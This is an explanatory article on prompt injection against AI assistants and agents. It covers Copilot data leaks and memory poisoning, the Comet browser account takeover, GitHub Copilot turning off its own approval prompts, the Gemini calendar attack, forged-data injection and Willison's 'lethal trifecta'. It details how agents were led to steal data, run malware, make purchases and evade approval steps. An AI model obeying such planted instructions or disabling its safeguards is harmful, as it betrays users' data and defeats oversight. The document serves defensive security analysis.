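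He also combined this way of sending data out with Copilot's memory, a feature that keeps notes about the user for later conversations. A document that looked like a biography of Einstein contained an instruction to save a note. Copilot summarized the document, asked the victim if the summary had been helpful, and saved the note whether she answered yes or no. From then on, whenever she put a password into a conversation, Copilot would send it out through the preview. The attacker could therefore plant the instruction long before there was anything to steal, and deleting the document would not stop the leak.

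Rehberger reported the preview leak on 16 October 2025. Microsoft told him in December that it had fixed the memory attack, but it did not close the route through fonts until 5 March 2026. According to Microsoft's documentation in April 2026, changes to memory left no entries in its audit log, so a company would have had little evidence of whether anybody had tampered with its employees' assistants.

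### SearchLeak: one click on a Microsoft link

Varonis, another security company, found a different way to get instructions into Copilot. Copilot's search page for businesses accepted a query as part of its web address, as many search engines do, but Copilot treated the query as instructions as well as a search string. An attacker could put instructions in a link to Microsoft's own site, and if an employee clicked it, Copilot would follow them as though she had typed them. Taler (2026) adds in *SearchLeak* that tools for catching malicious links tend to let this one through because the domain belongs to Microsoft.

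The instructions told Copilot to find an email and put its title in the address of an image. Microsoft had a safeguard that turned such images into harmless plain text, but it ran only after the answer was complete. Copilot displays its answers as it writes them, so the browser requested the image before the safeguard ran.

Microsoft's content security policy would still have blocked a request to the attacker's server, but it allowed requests to Bing. Bing can search for pictures similar to one at a given address, which it does by fetching that picture. The browser sent Bing an address on the attacker's server that contained the email's title, and Bing's server requested that address. In Taler's example, the title contains a security code, which might be enough to take over an account elsewhere.

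Two of the three flaws were old kinds of web bug, and Taler says the attack needed all three. Varonis had used the same entry point before, in an attack on the consumer version of Copilot called Reprompt. According to The Next Web, Varonis reported Reprompt in August 2025 and Microsoft fixed it in January 2026. The researchers were surprised that the technique still worked on the business version, which was supposed to have more safeguards.

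SC Media's *SearchLeak vulnerability allows data theft from Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise* reported that Microsoft fixed SearchLeak in early June 2026 and that customers had nothing to install. Taler mentions no victims. Accounts disagree about how severe the flaw was. Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails, MFA Codes* (2026) notes that Varonis called it critical while Microsoft scored it 6.5, partly because the victim had to click. The US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, and TechRadar reported ten out of ten. The ten probably comes from confusing Microsoft's score with its separate severity label, which was "critical".

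In August 2026 Varonis published details of another one-click leak in consumer Copilot, CoSnitch, which it had reported the previous December. According to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*, Copilot explained each refusal, and the researchers found the leak by using those explanations to work out what its safeguards would let through.

### ReLeak: three more exits

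Cato Networks, which sells network and AI security products, bought Aim Security in September 2025, and Aim Labs became Cato AI Labs. On 3 December 2026, the group presented three more zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot in *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026). This time the researchers used AI agents to write and test malicious prompts.

The attack again began with an email that the victim did not have to open, and Microsoft's classifier again failed to stop it. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot*, reports that Copilot refused a direct instruction from the hackers, who were Cato's researchers, but followed one they presented as a business requirement. EchoLeak's email was also written to look like routine office business.

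Infosecurity Magazine describes the three exits:

- Copilot put the data in the address of an image, and Bing fetched the address. Microsoft fixed this on 15 November 2026.
- Copilot created a file containing an address with the data in it, and Microsoft's background services requested the address. This worked with Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files. Microsoft fixed it on 11 November.
- Copilot ran a program that sent the data straight to an outside server. Microsoft fixed this on 17 September and scored it 8.6.

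The first is very close to SearchLeak's exit, although Cato did not report any of its findings until 29 July, well after Microsoft had fixed SearchLeak. Either the June fix left this use of Bing open or Cato found another one; the published accounts do not settle which. (Fadilpašić names Teams in place of Bing, but Infosecurity Magazine and Punto Informatico agree on Bing.)

The second route starts when Copilot saves the file to the company's online storage. The background services can send the data out after the conversation has ended, as Punto Informatico explains. A content security policy restricts only what a browser loads for a page, so it can't block a request that starts on Microsoft's servers.

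The third got around a sandbox, an environment that limits what running code can reach. Microsoft had documented that the sandbox blocked outgoing network traffic, but Cato's researchers found ways past the block. A customer who relied on the documentation would therefore have been wrong about what Copilot could do.

Each exit worked on its own. Cato suggested that an attacker could combine them, but did not demonstrate all three together. It knew of no affected customers.

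### What the fixes changed

From EchoLeak to ReLeak, each attack depended on Copilot following instructions that the user had not written, but the data left by different routes. After Microsoft closed the route through Teams, researchers got data out through fonts, Bing, saved files and the code sandbox. Some of the fixes were narrow. Reddy and Gujral report that after EchoLeak, Microsoft began to strip embedded images and the overlooked kind of link from incoming outside content. This does not stop data from leaving through a font in a preview or a program in a sandbox.

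Microsoft also worked on the entry point. By the time of ReLeak, Copilot refused blunt instructions. When Rehberger retried one of his attacks on consumer Copilot a few weeks before his talk, it consistently blocked his document. He thinks the memory fixes were mostly training and filtering. These measures make attacks take more work, but an attacker can keep rewording the text until something works. Cato's use of agents suggests that much of this work is now automated.

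Cato concluded that Microsoft had made "too little progress" since EchoLeak. Cato could gain from that conclusion, because it now sells products for the problem its researchers describe. Ravia's report on EchoLeak also ended by recommending Aim's guardrails. Varonis and Zenity have a similar interest. All three companies' technical findings are fairly reliable, because Microsoft and Salesforce accepted the reports and changed their products. Their claims about how easily an attacker could use the flaws, and how much data the attacker could take, deserve more caution.

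Progress is also hard to measure from successful attacks alone, because the researchers publish the attempts that worked and none of these accounts gives the number that failed. Even if Copilot became several times harder to attack between 2025 and 2026, the list of disclosures would look much the same. But Rehberger, whose post advertises no product, also thinks suppliers should limit what the assistant can do after an attack succeeds.

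Preventing data leaks from Copilot has become a bigger job as the product has grown. The route Rehberger found used its new preview, and two of the routes Cato found used its ability to create files and run code. All three features are useful, and none is mainly for sending data. A supplier who wants to close these routes has to check every such feature for requests it can cause, including requests made by older services not designed with language models in mind.

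## How does injected text lead an agent to act?

An attacker can use an agent to harm someone without taking any data. *MobileProbe* (2026) tests agents that operate phone apps. In one test, a user asks for one set of temporary tattoos and tells the agent to stop at the payment page, but a promotional message that the researchers added to the product description leads the agent to order two. In another, a user asks for a content filter on the social network Mastodon, built from keywords in a file, and the agent adds an extra keyword suggested by a fake dialog box in the app. The tattoo buyer might notice the mistake when confirming the order, but the Mastodon user has no confirmation step.

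Injected text causes unauthorized actions the same way it causes leaks, and the damage depends on what the agent's tools can do. If the agent can post, an attacker can publish in the user's name. If it can delete appointments or buy things, the attacker can make the user miss a meeting or spend the user's money. Permission to change settings is dangerous because some of those settings may be the limits on the agent itself. An agent that can run commands can do almost anything the user's own account can.

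### Browsers and whole computers

In October 2024 Anthropic released a test version of computer use, which let its model Claude operate a computer by looking at screenshots, clicking, typing and running commands. Within days, Johann Rehberger tried to make it install malware. Embrace The Red's *ZombAIs* describes how he set up a control server with Sliver, a program that security testers use to operate other machines remotely. He put a file online that would connect any computer that ran it to this server, and sent Claude to a web page containing his instructions.

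Claude followed the page's instructions on the first try, but it resisted downloading the file with a typed command and flagged the address as untrusted. Rehberger then rewrote the page as a plain request to download and start a support tool, as a scammer might ask a person to do. Claude clicked the link in Firefox. When it could not find the file in the download folder, it searched the computer for it, changed the file's permissions so that it could run, and ran it, which gave Rehberger control of the machine.

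His page did not mention the search or the permissions. An attacker who writes ordinary malware has to foresee such obstacles, but he only had to state a goal, and Claude worked out how to reach it. Willison (2024), in *ZombAIs*, called the attack "pretty much the simplest thing that can possibly work".

In this demonstration, the user only had to send Claude to the page, and nobody approved the download or the launch. Anthropic had warned users about this risk. TechRadar's *Claude AI and other systems could be vulnerable* quotes the company's advice to keep Claude away from sensitive data and actions, which is sensible for an experiment but hard to follow in a product meant to do the user's work.

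Comet, a web browser from the AI search company Perplexity, has a built-in assistant that can open pages and act on sites where the user is signed in. Brave makes a competing browser and examined Comet while developing a similar assistant. Chaikin and Sahib, in *Agentic Browser Security*, describe the attack that Brave demonstrated in the summer of 2025. An attacker leaves a comment on Reddit, with his instructions hidden behind a spoiler tag. A user opens the discussion and clicks the button that summarizes the page. The assistant then takes these steps:

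1. It opens the user's Perplexity account page and reads her email address.
2. It starts a new sign-in with that address, so Perplexity emails her a one-time code. To get a sign-in page although she is already signed in, it uses a slightly altered form of Perplexity's address, which the browser treats as a different site.
3. It opens Gmail, where she is also signed in, and reads the code.
4. It replies to the Reddit comment with her address and the code.

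The attacker can now take over her Perplexity account. The attack does send out data, but the code existed only because the assistant had requested it. A filter that checked for valuable outgoing documents would have found none.

Browsers have long had rules that stop one site from reading another, so a Reddit page can't read a Gmail tab. These rules don't help here because the assistant opens Gmail with the user's own access. Chaikin and Sahib ask why a browser should be able to read and send mail when the user only wants a summary of a Reddit discussion. The same question applies to most of the cases below.

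The user clicked one button and approved nothing afterwards. Brave reported the flaw on 25 July, and Perplexity's first fix, two days later, was incomplete. A test on 13 August suggested the flaw was fixed, but after publishing on 20 August, Brave found that it still wasn't fully fixed. In October, Brave's *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* (2025) described another attack on Comet, through screenshots, and one on the Fellou browser that began when its assistant navigated to a website. Brave has an interest in its competitors' flaws, but it documented the steps, and Perplexity acknowledged the first report.

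### Coding agents

Coding agents routinely run commands, for example to install a library or test a program, so vendors often require the programmer's approval first.

In mid-2025, GitHub Copilot could change files in a programmer's project without asking. One of those files stored some of the settings for VS Code, the Microsoft code editor that Copilot ran in. Adding an experimental setting to this file turned off every request for approval. Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot* explains that an attacker's text could make the agent add the setting, which took effect at once, and then run any command the attacker chose. The text could be in source code, a web page, a bug report or the output of another tool.

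In Rehberger's demonstration, a programmer used Copilot's chat with a file that contained the instructions, and the computer's calculator opened. Security researchers often open the calculator as a harmless way to show that they can run programs on someone else's machine. Rehberger also used the flaw to connect the computer to his control server. The programmer didn't approve any of this, because Copilot switched off the approval step before doing anything that needed approval. An attacker could also write the instructions in invisible characters, though this was less reliable and VS Code usually displayed a warning about such characters.

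Rehberger reported the flaw, CVE-2025-53773, on 29 June 2025. Microsoft already knew about it and fixed it in August. In the CVE Program's *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025), Microsoft scored it 7.8 out of 10 and noted that an attack needs some action by the user. The US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation when it assessed the flaw the day after publication.

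Rehberger found that Copilot could also write to other project files that can start programs or connect the agent to new MCP servers. Programmers who use two agents often keep both sets of settings in the same folder, so an attacker who controls one agent can have it loosen the restrictions on the other. Rehberger later called this "cross-agent privilege escalation", as Willison reported. Rehberger recommends having a person approve every file change before the agent makes it, which many other editors already allowed.

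The Copilot post was one of 29 that Rehberger published in August 2025 as the Month of AI Bugs, which was mainly about coding agents. Judging by the titles in Embrace The Red's *Wrap Up*, twelve posts are about data leaks. Seven are about an attacker running code or taking remote control, and they cover OpenAI's Codex, Amp, OpenHands, GitHub Copilot, Google's Jules, Amazon Q Developer and AWS's Kiro. In two more, on Devin and Manus, an injection made the agent expose part of its own machine to the internet. Willison points out in *The Summer of Johann* that the attack on OpenHands used the same request for a support tool that had worked on Claude ten months earlier.

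The month ended with AgentHopper, a virus Rehberger built for research. He had sketched the idea in the Copilot post. An attacker who can run code on a programmer's computer can copy his instructions into her other projects, and the agents of colleagues who download those projects will read them.

*Agentic ProbLLMs* (2026), a conference paper about the project, counts over two dozen previously unknown vulnerabilities. All were open to indirect injection, so the user at least had to let the agent read something an attacker had written. How much the user then had to approve varied by product. So many competing products have the same few flaws that the cause is probably a shared way of building them more than carelessness at one company. Embrace The Red's *The Month of AI Bugs* (2025) says that suppliers fixed many of the bugs but that some suppliers did not respond. These were all demonstrations,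 but real attackers later exploited a coding project's agent in the case known as Clinejection.

GitHub researcher Michael Stepankin also tested injections against Copilot's chat in VS Code. According to The Stack, he could reliably trick even Claude Sonnet 4, the model he found most resistant, and he concluded that users need to watch what the agent does.

### A calendar invitation that opens the windows

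Google's Gemini assistant can read a user's calendar and control home appliances. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) showed that a stranger could control those appliances through the calendar.

Google had taken precautions against this. Gemini's assistant consists of several agents, such as one for the calendar and one for the home, and a central model, the orchestrator, that selects which to use. Only the orchestrator can start an agent, and the agents cannot access each other's contexts. But the orchestrator has to process the calendar agent's output, including event titles, and anyone who sends an invitation can choose its title.

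In the demonstration, a user asks Gemini what is in his calendar this week. One of the events is the attacker's invitation, and its title contains an instruction to wait until the user says something like "thanks" and then open the windows. When the user thanks Gemini, the windows open. Because of the delay, the orchestrator itself starts the home agent in response to the user's message, so no agent breaks the rule against starting another.

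The researchers used similar titles to turn on the boiler and the lights, delete an appointment, and find a phone's approximate location by making it open a web page. They also made a phone join a Zoom meeting and send live video. They could open other apps only on Android. The user asked an everyday question and replied politely to the answer, but never approved any of these actions. The team used only its own accounts and an apartment it had access to.

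The user can set her calendar to hide invitations from unknown senders, but the researchers think most people keep the default, which shows them. The stricter setting also would not hide invitations from a former partner, a colleague or a boss, who are among the people most likely to want to know where she is.

The paper's best-known figure is that 73 percent of the threats pose a high to critical risk. The researchers based these ratings on each threat's possible damage and how easy it would be to carry out, not on how often attacks succeeded. They rated deleting an appointment a medium risk, partly because the user can restore it, and opening windows a critical risk, because someone could photograph the user at home. Their own list has ten of the fourteen threats at high or critical risk, or 71 percent. They also did not run a new demonstration of every threat. They relied on an earlier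 blog post for the planting of false information in Gemini's memory, and they inferred that a self-spreading worm was possible from an attack that stole an email's subject line.

The researchers reported the attacks to Google in February 2025. Google added confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of links, and classifiers to detect injections. In its statement, Google called the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had demonstrated them on video. The researchers estimated that a combination of defences they proposed would leave no risk above medium, but they did not build the defences or test them against attacks.

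### Instructions that stay behind

The invitation remains in the calendar after the conversation ends, so Gemini may read its title again the next time the user asks about her week. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) analyses the case and notes that this will happen only if the assistant retrieves the event. An attacker can affect later conversations more reliably through an assistant's memory, as in Rehberger's attack on Copilot with the Einstein biography.

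The CoSnitch flaws in consumer Copilot allowed an attack on its memory as well as the one-click leak. Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) describes a web page that contains an ordinary article about cloud security and text hidden from human readers. When a user asks Copilot to summarize the page, it returns a normal summary but also follows the hidden text and saves an instruction from the attacker in its memory. The user has not approved this change and has no reason to suspect it.

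From then on, the instruction applied in every conversation. In one of Varonis's examples, Copilot told the user that a known security flaw posed no risk. The attacker receives nothing from this, but a company that believed the answer might leave the flaw unrepaired. Changing a password or signing out of every device did not remove the instruction, because it was stored in the account's memory. Users can delete it in the memory settings, although probably few do, so it does not always persist "forever", as Varonis says it does.

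Microsoft fixed CoSnitch on 18 August 2026, about eight months after Varonis reported it. Microsoft rated its severity 8.8 out of 10, according to TechRadar. Varonis saw no sign that anyone had used the attack outside its own tests.

The saved text can be a false fact rather than an instruction. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) presents GhostWriter, a two-phase attack on agents with memory. An attacker first emails the user to say that a colleague has a new address, and the agent saves this as a fact. When the user later asks the agent to write to that colleague, the agent looks up the address in its memory and sends the message to the attacker. The attacker has no influence over what the user asks or how the agent searches its memory, and only has to wait for an ordinary request. The user has no chance to approve the address unless the agent shows it to her before sending.

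GhostWriter is also a demonstration in a controlled evaluation. Promptfoo's *GhostWriter Persistent Memory Poisoning in Tool-Using Agents* lists the models tested as GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B. These models are smaller or older, so the results may not carry over to the strongest ones.

*When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies personal agents that also work in the background. The researchers trained a model to write the attacker's email, rewarding it when a simulated agent saved false information from the email to memory and did not mention it to the user. The attacker can send only one email and gets no feedback. The benchmark has 108 cases, covering both false facts and false preferences, and runs on a real email system.

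A memory attack succeeds only if the agent saves the injected text and later acts on it. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) measured these steps separately in *Hidden in Memory*. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) therefore cautions that the rate at which agents act on saved text isn't the success rate of the whole attack. If an agent saved the injected text in 50 percent of attempts and acted on it in 60 percent of those cases, the attack would succeed 30 percent of the time.

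Real companies also use memory poisoning for advertising. Microsoft (2026) found companies that hide instructions in "Summarize with AI" buttons. Clicking the button opens the visitor's assistant with a prompt that asks for a summary and also tries to make the assistant remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it first. The visitor approves only the summary. The harm is small compared with an open window, but she may get slanted advice long after she has forgotten the page.

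### Forged facts

The false address in GhostWriter works because the agent treats it as true. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, July 2026) describes "agent data injection", a way to forge facts that an agent has much better reason to trust, such as who sent an email or which button has which number.

A mail tool labels the parts of each message it returns. The mail service supplies the sender's address, which is usually trustworthy, while the sender writes the body and can put anything in it. Quotation marks, brackets and line breaks show where one part ends and the next begins. Ordinary software reads these marks by strict rules, but a language model only estimates what they mean. If an attacker writes similar marks in the body of an email, the model may interpret part of the body as a second email, from whatever sender the attacker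 names.

Let I be the instructions in the context, D the trusted data, U the untrusted data and A the attacker's text, which arrives as part of U. In the usual kind of injection, the model behaves as if A had been part of the instructions:

LLM(I, D, U + A) ≈ LLM(I + A, D, U)

In agent data injection, it behaves as if A had been part of the trusted data:

LLM(I, D, U + A) ≈ LLM(I, D + A, U)

The agent keeps working on the user's task but relies on false information. Choi and colleagues classify this as indirect prompt injection, although the attacker doesn't have to tell the model to do anything new.

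In one attack on web agents, a product review is enough to make the agent buy something. The agent's software numbers the items on a page and sends the model a text list of them. The model replies with the number of the item to click, and the software clicks it. The attacker writes a review containing a line that looks like another entry in the list, a "Read More" button with the number that belongs to "Buy Now". To read all the reviews, the model replies with that number, and the software buys the product. The attacker can work out the number beforehand because the software counts from the top of the page.

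The researchers demonstrated this on Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and a browser agent called Nanobrowser. They carried out two other attacks on the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI:

| The attacker writes | The model sees | The user asks for | The user approves | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A product review | A "Read More" button | A summary of the reviews | In Claude in Chrome, a click on an unnamed item | An unwanted purchase |
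| A comment on a bug report | A fix from the project's maintainer | The maintainer's fix | A command, presented as that fix | The attacker's command runs on the user's computer |
| The description of a proposed code change | A record of a code check that never took place | A review, and a merge if the code is safe | The merge, presented as safe | Malicious code enters the project |

In the coding attacks, the agents did ask for approval, but they justified their requests with the forged facts. A careful programmer would read that the maintainer had recommended the command and would have no reason to refuse. She could check the bug report or the code herself, but she had given that job to the agent.

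Choi and colleagues measured how often the forgery worked on six 2025 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google by asking simple questions about data, such as who wrote the first comment. With JSON, a common format for such data, the attacks succeeded in 31 to 43 percent of cases. With lists of web page items, success ranged from 33 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro to 100 percent for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini. The forged marks did not have to be correct. On GPT-5.2, attacks that used dollar signs in place of quotation marks succeeded 39 percent of the time, compared with 42 percent for escaped quotation marks. Forging a complete record worked much better than forging a few fields.

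They also tested a whole agent, running on GPT-5.2, in a simulated office with email, banking and other services. Their 108 attacks succeeded 49 percent of the time, compared with 0.2 percent for the 935 conventional injections that came with the benchmark. The 49 percent rate is high in itself, but the comparison probably exaggerates the difference. The conventional attacks had been public for some time, so suppliers could prepare their models for them, and a determined attacker would write new ones.

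A classifier meant to detect injections caught 326 of the conventional attacks and none of the new ones. A safeguard that compares the agent's actions with the user's request let 94 of the 108 through because the actions matched the request. Adding random tags to the names of data fields cut the success rate to 29 percent with little downside. OpenAI's browser, ChatGPT Atlas, already used random identifiers for the items on a page, and the "Buy Now" attack failed there. A system that strictly tracked where each piece of data came from stopped all 108 attacks, but it reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 87 percent to 37 percent.

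An attacker has to know how the agent formats its data. If the software runs on the user's computer, the attacker can inspect it to find out. For formats used only on the supplier's servers, the researchers had to jailbreak the models to get the details. The Hacker News reports that this worked on GPT, Claude and Gemini, with varying effort. Nobody has publicly reported a real attack of this kind. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic confirmed that the method works, but Woohyuk Choi told The Hacker News that his team had not heard of any finished or planned fix.

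## What is the lethal trifecta?

Every data theft described so far depended on three things. The assistant could reach private data, it read text an attacker had written, and it could get information to somewhere the attacker would see it. On 16 June 2025, Willison named this combination the lethal trifecta and warned that an attacker can easily trick an agent with all three into handing over its user's data.

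He defined each condition broadly:

- Access to private data: the agent can read a mailbox, a private code project, a customer database or anything else its user wants to keep from strangers. Willison notes that this is one of the most common reasons for giving a model tools.
- Exposure to untrusted content: text or images under an attacker's control can reach the model, for example in a web page, an email, a shared document or a bug report.
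- The ability to communicate externally: the agent can cause a request or message that carries data out. Loading an image is enough, and so is showing the user a link to click.

One tool can meet more than one condition. A tool that only reads email provides both private data and untrusted content, because anyone can send email to the mailbox. None of the conditions is a bug, so a product can meet all three while working exactly as its maker intended.

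### How the idea got its name

In *Model Context Protocol has prompt injection security problems*, published on 9 April, Willison (2025) described two dangerous combinations. The first was untrusted content with tools that act for the user, because an attacker can then use those tools. The second, which he called "the other toxic combination", was private data, untrusted instructions and a way to send data out. Only the second became the lethal trifecta, so the definition doesn't cover attacks that just make an agent buy or delete something.

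A case six weeks later involved Duo, the assistant in GitLab, a service where programmers store code. Legit Security's *Remote Prompt Injection in GitLab Duo Leads to Source Code Theft* describes how the company's researchers hid instructions in the code of a public project. When a user asked Duo an ordinary question about that code, Duo fetched a code change from one of her private projects and put it, encoded, into the address of an image. Her browser then requested the image from the attacker's server. Duo could read everything the user could, and the program that removed dangerous HTML from its answers let image tags through.

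Legit Security reported this to GitLab on 12 February 2025. GitLab then stopped Duo from displaying images and forms that point to outside sites, so data could no longer leave that way. In a 23 May note on the case, Willison (2025) listed the three conditions together and wrote that he had seen the pattern many times, but did not yet have a name for it. The phrase "lethal trifecta" seems to appear first in a note by Willison (2025) three days later, about GitHub's MCP server.

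The 16 June post lists 17 cases, beginning with ChatGPT in April 2023. Vendors had promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the route through which data could be sent out.

### Why removing one condition should be enough

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A model may obey any instruction in its context, whoever wrote it, and nobody can guarantee that it won't.
2. To steal data through a model, an attacker needs something to steal, a way to get his instructions in and a way to get the data out.
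3. If a system lacks any one of these, he can't steal data through it, even if the model obeys every instruction it reads.

The conclusion follows from the second premise alone. The first premise shows why the conclusion matters, because a model that reliably ignored strangers' instructions could operate safely under all three conditions.

The argument shows that a system without one of the conditions is safe from this kind of theft, but not that an attacker will succeed against a system with all three. Willison's "easily" is a separate claim about how well attacks work, and better models could make it outdated without affecting the argument's conclusion.

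The argument does assume that the removal is complete. A designer has to account for every route by which data can leave, and EchoLeak got data out through one in Teams that Microsoft had missed.

Someone also has to recognize which content is untrusted. Willison, in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, discusses an attack by Zenity on Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. Many companies automatically turn customers' support emails into tickets in Jira, the system their programmers use to track work. A programmer who asks Cursor to look at a ticket may therefore be giving it a stranger's text, even though the ticket is in an internal system. In the attack, the ticket led the agent to find a secret access token in the code and send it out. Cursor replied that this was a known issue and advised users to connect only to sources with trusted content. Willison thought that would be pretty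 difficult because attackers have so many ways to get text to the model.

Memory makes it even harder to count how many parts of the trifecta an agent has. An agent that saved an attacker's instruction in memory on Monday still has untrusted content on Friday, even if it reads nothing from outside that day.

### One email assistant, eight versions

An email assistant can have any combination of the three conditions. The table assumes that the model follows every injected instruction it reads and that the designer has completely removed each missing condition. The assistant can also delete messages from any mailbox it reads.

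| Private data | Untrusted content | External communication | What the assistant does | What an attacker can do with injected text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | Corrects a message the user has typed | Nothing, because his text never reaches the model |
| Yes | No | No | Searches messages the user wrote herself, without the text she quoted | Nothing |
| No | No | Yes | Sends messages the user dictates | Nothing |
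| Yes | No | Yes | Searches the user's own messages and sends new ones for her | Nothing, though the assistant may still send something to the wrong person by mistake |
| No | Yes | No | Summarizes newsletters in a separate mailbox | Falsify the summaries or delete newsletters |
| Yes | Yes | No | Summarizes the whole mailbox | Falsify the summaries, or hide and delete messages, but not receive any |
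| No | Yes | Yes | Answers public inquiries one at a time, using published information | Send spam or fraudulent messages from the owner's address |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Summarizes the whole mailbox and sends replies | Steal the user's messages, and do everything listed above |

Removing untrusted content protects the user best, since it leaves the attacker no way to reach the model. But few people want an email assistant that can't read mail from other people. Removing all of it is also hard, because the user's own messages usually quote the ones she was answering, and the assistant has to leave those quotations out. Private data is similarly hard to keep from the assistant for public inquiries. If it handled several inquiries in one context, one customer's message could make it reveal another's.

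The version of the assistant that reads the whole mailbox but can't send anything is probably the most useful compromise, but an attacker can still use it to mislead the user. In Legit Security's tests, hidden text made GitLab Duo recommend a malicious software package, present a link to a false sign-in page as trustworthy and describe a malicious code change as safe. None of these attacks required private data. Even if the assistant can't send data, a false summary might persuade the user to send it herself, for example by telling her to read a security code to someone over the phone.

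In *My Lethal Trifecta talk at the Bay Area AI Security Meetup* (August 2025), Willison acknowledged that the trifecta covers only data theft. An agent whose tools can do damage without leaking anything has "a whole other set of problems", he wrote, and exposure to malicious instructions alone could be enough to cause trouble. To prevent theft, he considers the agent's ability to send data out the easiest of the three conditions to remove.

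### Two tools put to the test

An MCP server is a program that provides tools to a model, and it usually runs on the user's computer. GitHub's official server lets an agent read and change the code projects, or repositories, in a user's account.

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes an attack on a demonstration account with several private repositories and a public one containing a Pac-Man game. Anyone on GitHub can file an issue, such as a bug report, on a public repository. The researchers, Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner, filed one that contained instructions. Then, acting as the user, they asked Claude Opus 4, then a very recent model, to look at the open issues. Claude read the private repositories and wrote what it found into a pull request, or proposed code change, on the public repository. Anyone could now read the names of the private repositories, the user's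 salary and a plan to move to South America.

Here the private repositories are the private data, the issues are the untrusted content, and the public pull request is the means of sending data out. Willison had worried that users would combine these from several servers, but GitHub's server had all three by itself. The program Claude ran in asks the user to approve each tool call by default, but Invariant Labs points out that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching.

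The server's code contained no flaw for GitHub to fix. Invariant Labs suggested limiting an agent to one repository per session. That would have stopped this attack, because an agent that had opened the public game's repository could not then have opened a private one. The company sells a product that can enforce this limit, but the reasoning does not depend on the product.

Supabase hosts databases for software developers. In July 2025, Willison (2025) discussed an attack on its MCP server that the company General Analysis had described. A customer files a support ticket containing instructions, and a developer asks the Cursor agent to list the latest tickets. The agent reads the ticket, copies secret access tokens from another table and adds them to the ticket as a new message, where the customer can read them. The database's rules limiting which rows each person can see do not prevent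 this, because the agent uses the developer's account, which bypasses them.

Supabase's server has a read-only mode that would have prevented this. Supabase says this mode runs queries as a database user without write permission and turns off other tools that change things. The agent can still read the tokens and the malicious ticket, but it can't write the tokens into the ticket.

This stops the tokens from leaving through the server, but they can still leave if Cursor can also open web pages or run commands. Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) calls prompt injection the number one concern even in read-only mode. Supabase had also tried wrapping query results in warnings to the model and using classifiers to find dangerous content, which reduced the risk but didn't eliminate it. It knew of no customer who had lost data through the server.

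Supabase mainly recommends removing a different condition, private data, by connecting agents only to test databases with invented or disguised records. The company admits that many people who build software with AI have no test database and work directly on the live one. For them, it recommends read-only mode in its documentation, but in July 2026 the basic sample configuration in its code repository still did not turn that mode on.

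Read-only modes can also fail. Datadog Security Labs found that in another MCP server for databases, a query could end the read-only transaction and then run more commands outside it. OSV's *CVE-2025-59333* records a similar failure in a third server. Both servers therefore still had a way to send data out, despite their read-only modes. Supabase's method looks sturdier because the database's own permissions enforce the restriction.

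### How users assemble it without noticing

Because MCP users add servers one at a time, an agent can acquire its third condition from a server that doesn't look dangerous.

A user who tried to track which parts of the trifecta her tools provide could still get it wrong. In another demonstration by Invariant Labs, which Willison described in April 2025, a user has connected her WhatsApp account to her assistant. She then installs a server whose only tool gives a fact of the day. The server seems to have no access to private data and no way to send any, but the model reads the tool's description, which the attacker changes after the user has approved the tool. The new description makes the assistant send her messages to the attacker's number, with her earlier conversations attached.

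Cursor, the assistant in this example, asks the user for approval before sending. The request shows a harmless greeting followed by a long run of spaces, which pushes the stolen text past the right edge of the window, and Cursor hid the scroll bar by default. Willison added that the WhatsApp server might be vulnerable even without a malicious server alongside it, because a stranger can send the user a message.

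The MCP specification states that a person "SHOULD" always be able to refuse a tool call. Willison wanted developers to treat that as a "MUST" and to warn users when a tool's description changes. He still thinks it is unfair to expect users to understand the trifecta and check every combination of tools themselves. Vendors can block the ways data could leave their own products, but they can't do much about the tools a user chooses to combine.

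### Why he doesn't rely on filters

Another approach is to keep all three conditions and detect the attacks. Companies sell filters, often called guardrails, that are supposed to do this. Willison has distrusted them since 2023, when he objected to a success rate of 95 percent. In his August 2025 talk, he said that even 99 percent is a failing grade in application security, and that if defenses against SQL injection worked only 99 percent of the time, thieves would have emptied everyone's bank accounts decades ago.

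The reason is that an attacker can try again. If a filter stops 99 percent of attempts and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts gets through is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

which is 63 percent for 100 attempts and 95 percent for 300. Real attempts are not independent. A filter that blocks a message once will probably block an identical one, which helps the defender, but an attacker can also learn from each failure and change the wording. The calculation gives only a rough idea of why a rate that sounds excellent may not be enough.

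He has even less faith in adding a plea to the system prompt, which he calls "prompt begging". The attacker's text usually comes later in the context than the plea, and the attacker can phrase it in any number of ways.

The case against filters was stronger in 2025 than it is now. Willison reports in *163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”* that 6,000 attempts to get a secret out of one email assistant failed in 2026. He agrees that newer models are much harder to attack, but he still would not deploy a system in which a successful injection could do irreversible damage.

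### From a blog to The Economist

Willison chose the name "lethal trifecta" because people can't guess its meaning, and he hoped they would look up the three things it refers to. He thinks people misunderstand "prompt injection" because they guess what it means, and usually guess jailbreaking.

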